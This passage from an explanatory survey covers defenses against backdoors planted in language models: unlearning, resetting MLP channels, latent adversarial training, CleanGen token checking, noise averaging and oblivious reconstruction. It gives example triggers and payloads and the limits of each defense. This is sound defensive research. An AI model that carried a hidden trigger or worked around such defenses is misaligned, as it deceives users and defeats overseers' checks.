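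In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, unlearning the German backdoor or either of the backdoors that changed letter case also disabled the French one. Unlearning the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact. The same amount of training on clean text without triggers had no effect on the backdoors, so the effect here clearly came from the unlearning.

To predict which backdoors would disappear together, Bouger and colleagues measured how unlearning changed the activations:

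distance = Σⱼ |aⱼ − bⱼ|

When the French backdoor is the target, bⱼ is the average change in component j of the model, on prompts that contain the French trigger, after training to unlearn that backdoor. The value aⱼ is the average change on the same prompts after training to unlearn a different backdoor, such as German. A small distance means that both kinds of training changed the model by similar amounts in the same places. The French backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell below a certain point, then failed abruptly. Across all the backdoors in the eight-billion-weight Llama model, the rank correlation between distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect.

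Unlearning a known backdoor also works against an unknown one when removing either would change the model in much the same way. A defender can't check this in advance, because measuring the distance between the two changes requires the unknown trigger.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception. Unlearning other types of backdoor barely affected them, and unlearning one didn't reliably disable the other. This is discouraging if an attacker's payload is a fixed string, such as a command to download a script. *Backdoor Collapse* tests a related method, which plants known backdoors and trains the model to give normal answers. It reports better results, with an average attack success rate of 4.41 percent.

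One experiment comes closer to a volunteer run because the Gaperon models it used already had French and German backdoors from pre-training. Bouger and colleagues added the others later, and unlearning the lowercase one weakened both of the older backdoors. A defender can therefore sometimes weaken a backdoor from pre-training by unlearning one planted afterwards.

However, nearly all the triggers were three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu", so the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of odd words. When the researchers replaced the trigger for positive tone with ten owl emojis, unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the owl backdoor. Unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, though, so unlearning one backdoor can sometimes weaken another whose trigger looks different. These results don't show that unlearning three odd words would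 disable a backdoor triggered by an ordinary town name.

Unlearning changed the eight-billion-weight Llama and Qwen models' scores on three standard tests by at most about one point. Planting the backdoors lowered scores more, because it involved 50 steps of extra training on web text. That training reduced the Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7 to 70.0.

### Resetting the suspicious parts

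A defender can also try to find the parts of a model that backdoors generally use and reset them. In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) looked for those parts in a Llama model by undoing the poisoned changes to one type of component at a time. The backdoor still worked after they undid the changes to the attention heads, but it stopped when they undid the changes to the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. They had to undo at least 12 neighboring blocks, so the backdoor was spread widely through the model, much as Khilar found in smaller ones.

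Their method uses the suspect model as its own reference:

1. Make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Fine-tune one copy in each pair on clean examples, and the other on the same examples plus a made-up backdoor. Every pair gets a different trigger and payload.
2. Subtract the weights of the clean copy from those of the backdoored copy. Any backdoor already in the suspect model is in both copies, so it largely cancels out, leaving the changes that the made-up backdoor caused.
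3. Score each channel (a small group of weights in an MLP block) by how much it changed and how consistently.
4. Reset the channels with the highest scores in the suspect model, then fine-tune it on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

The score for channel j is

score = average size of Δᵢⱼ + λ × average of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₖⱼ))

Here Δᵢⱼ is the change to that channel in pair i. The second average runs over every two different pairs, i and k, and is large if the made-up backdoors pushed the channel in the same direction. λ sets the weight of this agreement. In practice, the score's effectiveness came mostly from the size of the changes. On one refusal backdoor, ranking channels by size alone cut the backdoor's success rate to 10.3 percent, compared with 10.7 percent for the combined score and 77 percent for agreement alone, though the combined score preserved slightly more of the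 model's ability.

Li and Kim tested the method against backdoors planted in five ways, with triggers that included "BadMagic" and "Current year: 2024". The table shows average attack success rates for the two Llama models when the defender could change all the weights.

| Payload and model | Before | After clean fine-tuning alone | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed tone, 7 billion weights | 28% | 30% | 2% |
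| Changed tone, 13 billion | 52% | 52% | 3% |
| Refusal to answer, 7 billion | 82% | 83% | 7% |
| Refusal to answer, 13 billion | 85% | 88% | 26% |

The method did much better than fine-tuning on the same 200 examples. But in the larger model, a quarter of triggered prompts still produced a refusal even after the researchers reset 8 percent of its MLP channels. The method raised the conversation score of one backdoored seven-billion-weight model from 3.5 to 5.7 out of 10, compared with 6.3 for the clean model. Its score on school mathematics rose from 13.6 to 17.6 percent but remained below the clean model's 23.0 percent.

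These tests don't show whether the method would work on an unfamiliar backdoor. In the paper's illustration, the attacker uses the trigger "BadMagic" and the payload "You are stupid!", while the defender's made-up versions include "PurpleWolf" and "You are garbage!". The method may benefit a lot from this similarity. The attackers in the main tests also hadn't trained their backdoors to avoid the channels that the method resets. Nobody has tried the method on a 72-billion-weight model with a backdoor from pre-training.

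### Other treatments

In latent adversarial training, the defender searches for small changes to the model's activations that make it misbehave, then trains it to behave normally in spite of them, without looking for particular weights. If one of these changes resembles the effect of the unknown trigger, the training should weaken the backdoor. In one version the defender specifies the bad behavior in advance, which helps only if they have guessed what the backdoor does. Researchers have tested the approach on image classifiers, text classifiers and language models with planted backdoors, so the evidence for it comes from artificial tests, as it does for the other methods.

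*Simulate and Eliminate* describes a method that simulates the effect of an unknown trigger, then trains the model to respond normally to it. *Lethe* (2025) instead merges the suspect model with one trained on a small clean dataset, which should dilute the backdoor.

Most users would be treating a model that has no backdoor, so harm to clean models matters as well. *Plato's Form* (2026) tests this with a method that compares pairs of clean and backdoored models to learn the direction in which backdoors move the weights, then removes that component from the suspect model. A clean model has little of that component, and its performance hardly changed. It's unclear, though, where a defender would get suitable pairs for a model trained from scratch.

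A user could also leave the backdoor in place and correct the output as the model generates it. *CleanGen* (2024) uses a second, possibly weaker model to check each token. If the suspect model assigns a token a much higher probability than the second model does, the second model supplies a replacement. This relies on the second model not having the same backdoor, which seems plausible if a different group trained it on different data. The second model also has to run whenever the suspect one is in use.

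### Averaging over noisy copies

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a noise-averaging defense with a proof. The user makes many copies of an input, adds a little random noise to each, and averages the model's answers, which requires only black-box access.

Against their signature backdoor, for example, the noise changes the digits that hold the signature. Almost none of the noisy copies then has a valid signature, so the model's average answer is close to what it would have been without one.

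More generally, suppose the attacker may move an input by a total distance of t, and the noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The share of noisy copies that the model approves can then change by at most

2Φ(t/2σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve value is below z. If t is a fifth of σ, the share can change by at most 8 percentage points. An application that the model refuses in 90 percent of noisy copies would still get a refusal in at least 82 percent after the attacker's change. If t is four times σ, the limit is 95 points, which is hardly any protection.

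The user therefore has to know how large the attacker's change can be and choose noise larger than that. The noise also hides real differences between inputs, so the averaged answers are accurate only if changing an input by that much rarely changes the right answer.

Even then, the proof covers only backdoors triggered by a small change to an input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that an attacker can instead corrupt a whole neighborhood of inputs. Suppose a tax office's model always clears a certain person's return, along with every similar return. All the noisy copies of that return get the same corrupted answer, so averaging the answers doesn't correct it. If the neighborhood is small enough, the model's overall accuracy barely drops.

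### Rebuilding the answer from other answers

The defense in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* avoids this problem by running the model on random inputs far from the one the attacker chose. The paper compares this to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Its first example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to a random 15 percent of problems. To find 38 + 47, pick a random number, say 71, and ask the program for three other results:

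38 + 71 = 9, 47 − 71 = 76, and 9 + 76 = 85

The 71 cancels out, leaving the right answer, 85. The program never received the original question, so an attacker who had corrupted only the answer to 38 + 47 would not change the result. All three results are correct about 61 percent of the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes a mistake very unlikely.

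A similar method works for a model whose correct answers follow a linear formula. To find the answer for an input x, the user picks two random points that lie on a line with x, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two answers to x. The points are chosen so that each one on its own looks like an ordinary random input, and the attacker can't have corrupted the model's answers to many such inputs without reducing its accuracy. Repeating the process and taking the median removes the occasional bad answer.

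This method loses precision because extending the line magnifies errors. With 100 input numbers, the basic version can guarantee a house-price estimate to within $1,000 only if the model is already accurate to within 50 cents on most houses. The attacker can still choose where the estimate falls within that $1,000 margin. An improved version removes any systematic bias, but it assumes that the noise in the real data is harmless, and it needs some correctly labeled examples.

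Another of the paper's methods produces a whole clean model. It covers functions of yes-or-no values that depend on a limited number of strong patterns, such as short decision trees. Any sufficiently accurate model must contain the same patterns, so the defender uses the suspect model only to identify them, then measures the strength of each from their own labeled data. This leaves the attacker no influence over the result. The accuracy requirement is again severe. For a tree that checks up to seven of the 128 yes-or-no values in each input, the suspect model can be wrong on at most about two inputs in a million.

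Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define success without referring to triggers. The treated model must be essentially the same as one drawn from a set of clean models that the defender specified independently of the suspect model. This must hold however the attacker built the suspect, so the definition also covers undetectable backdoors. The user can check the suspect's accuracy with random examples, but usually has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure.

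Without such structure, the approach offers no advantage. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a model's answer to one question doesn't help predict the correct answer to another. The paper proves that in this case a defender with black-box access can do no better, up to a constant factor, than collecting labeled examples and training a new model.

### Why the proofs don't cover open-ended text

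Noise averaging needs inputs that can change by small amounts and outputs that can be averaged, but in text, a token can't change slightly and two essays can't be averaged into a third. A defender could swap random words instead, but a trigger might be the topic of the whole prompt, and enough swaps to hide the topic would also hide the question. No known limit on trigger size applies when the trigger is a subject or a writing style.

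The oblivious methods require a known distribution of inputs and a formula that relates the answer to one input to the answers to others. Nobody has a formula that derives good advice about a lawn in Ludlow from the answers to randomly chosen prompts. Many different answers could also be equally good, whereas the theorems assume something close to a single correct value. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave open whether common kinds of real data have suitable structure.

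### The user can't check that it worked

For language models, every success rate above comes from researchers who knew the trigger. A user who doesn't know it would see normal answers before and after the treatment.

The user can still base a guess on the published rates, as they can after a clean scan. Huang and colleagues' unlearning step disabled 35 of 40 backdoors. If the same rate applied, the step would cut the chance of a working backdoor to an eighth of what it was. But the researchers chose the backdoors in those tests, and the user can't tell whether any backdoor in their model is similar.

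A user who has planted a known backdoor can check whether the treatment removed it, but the attacker's backdoor may survive even when the known one is gone. In the same 40 runs, the known backdoor stopped working completely in 37, while the attacker's original backdoor still worked at least 5 percent of the time in five. So in at least two runs, the user's check would have shown complete removal while the attacker's backdoor still worked.

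For a more demanding check, a colleague could plant several practice backdoors with different kinds of triggers and payloads before the treatment, without telling the person who carries it out. If any survived, the treatment was inadequate. If they all disappeared, that would be some evidence that it works on backdoors like those. But the practice backdoors would have been added recently by fine-tuning, while a volunteer might have planted one midway through pre-training, with a kind of trigger that nobody thought to include.
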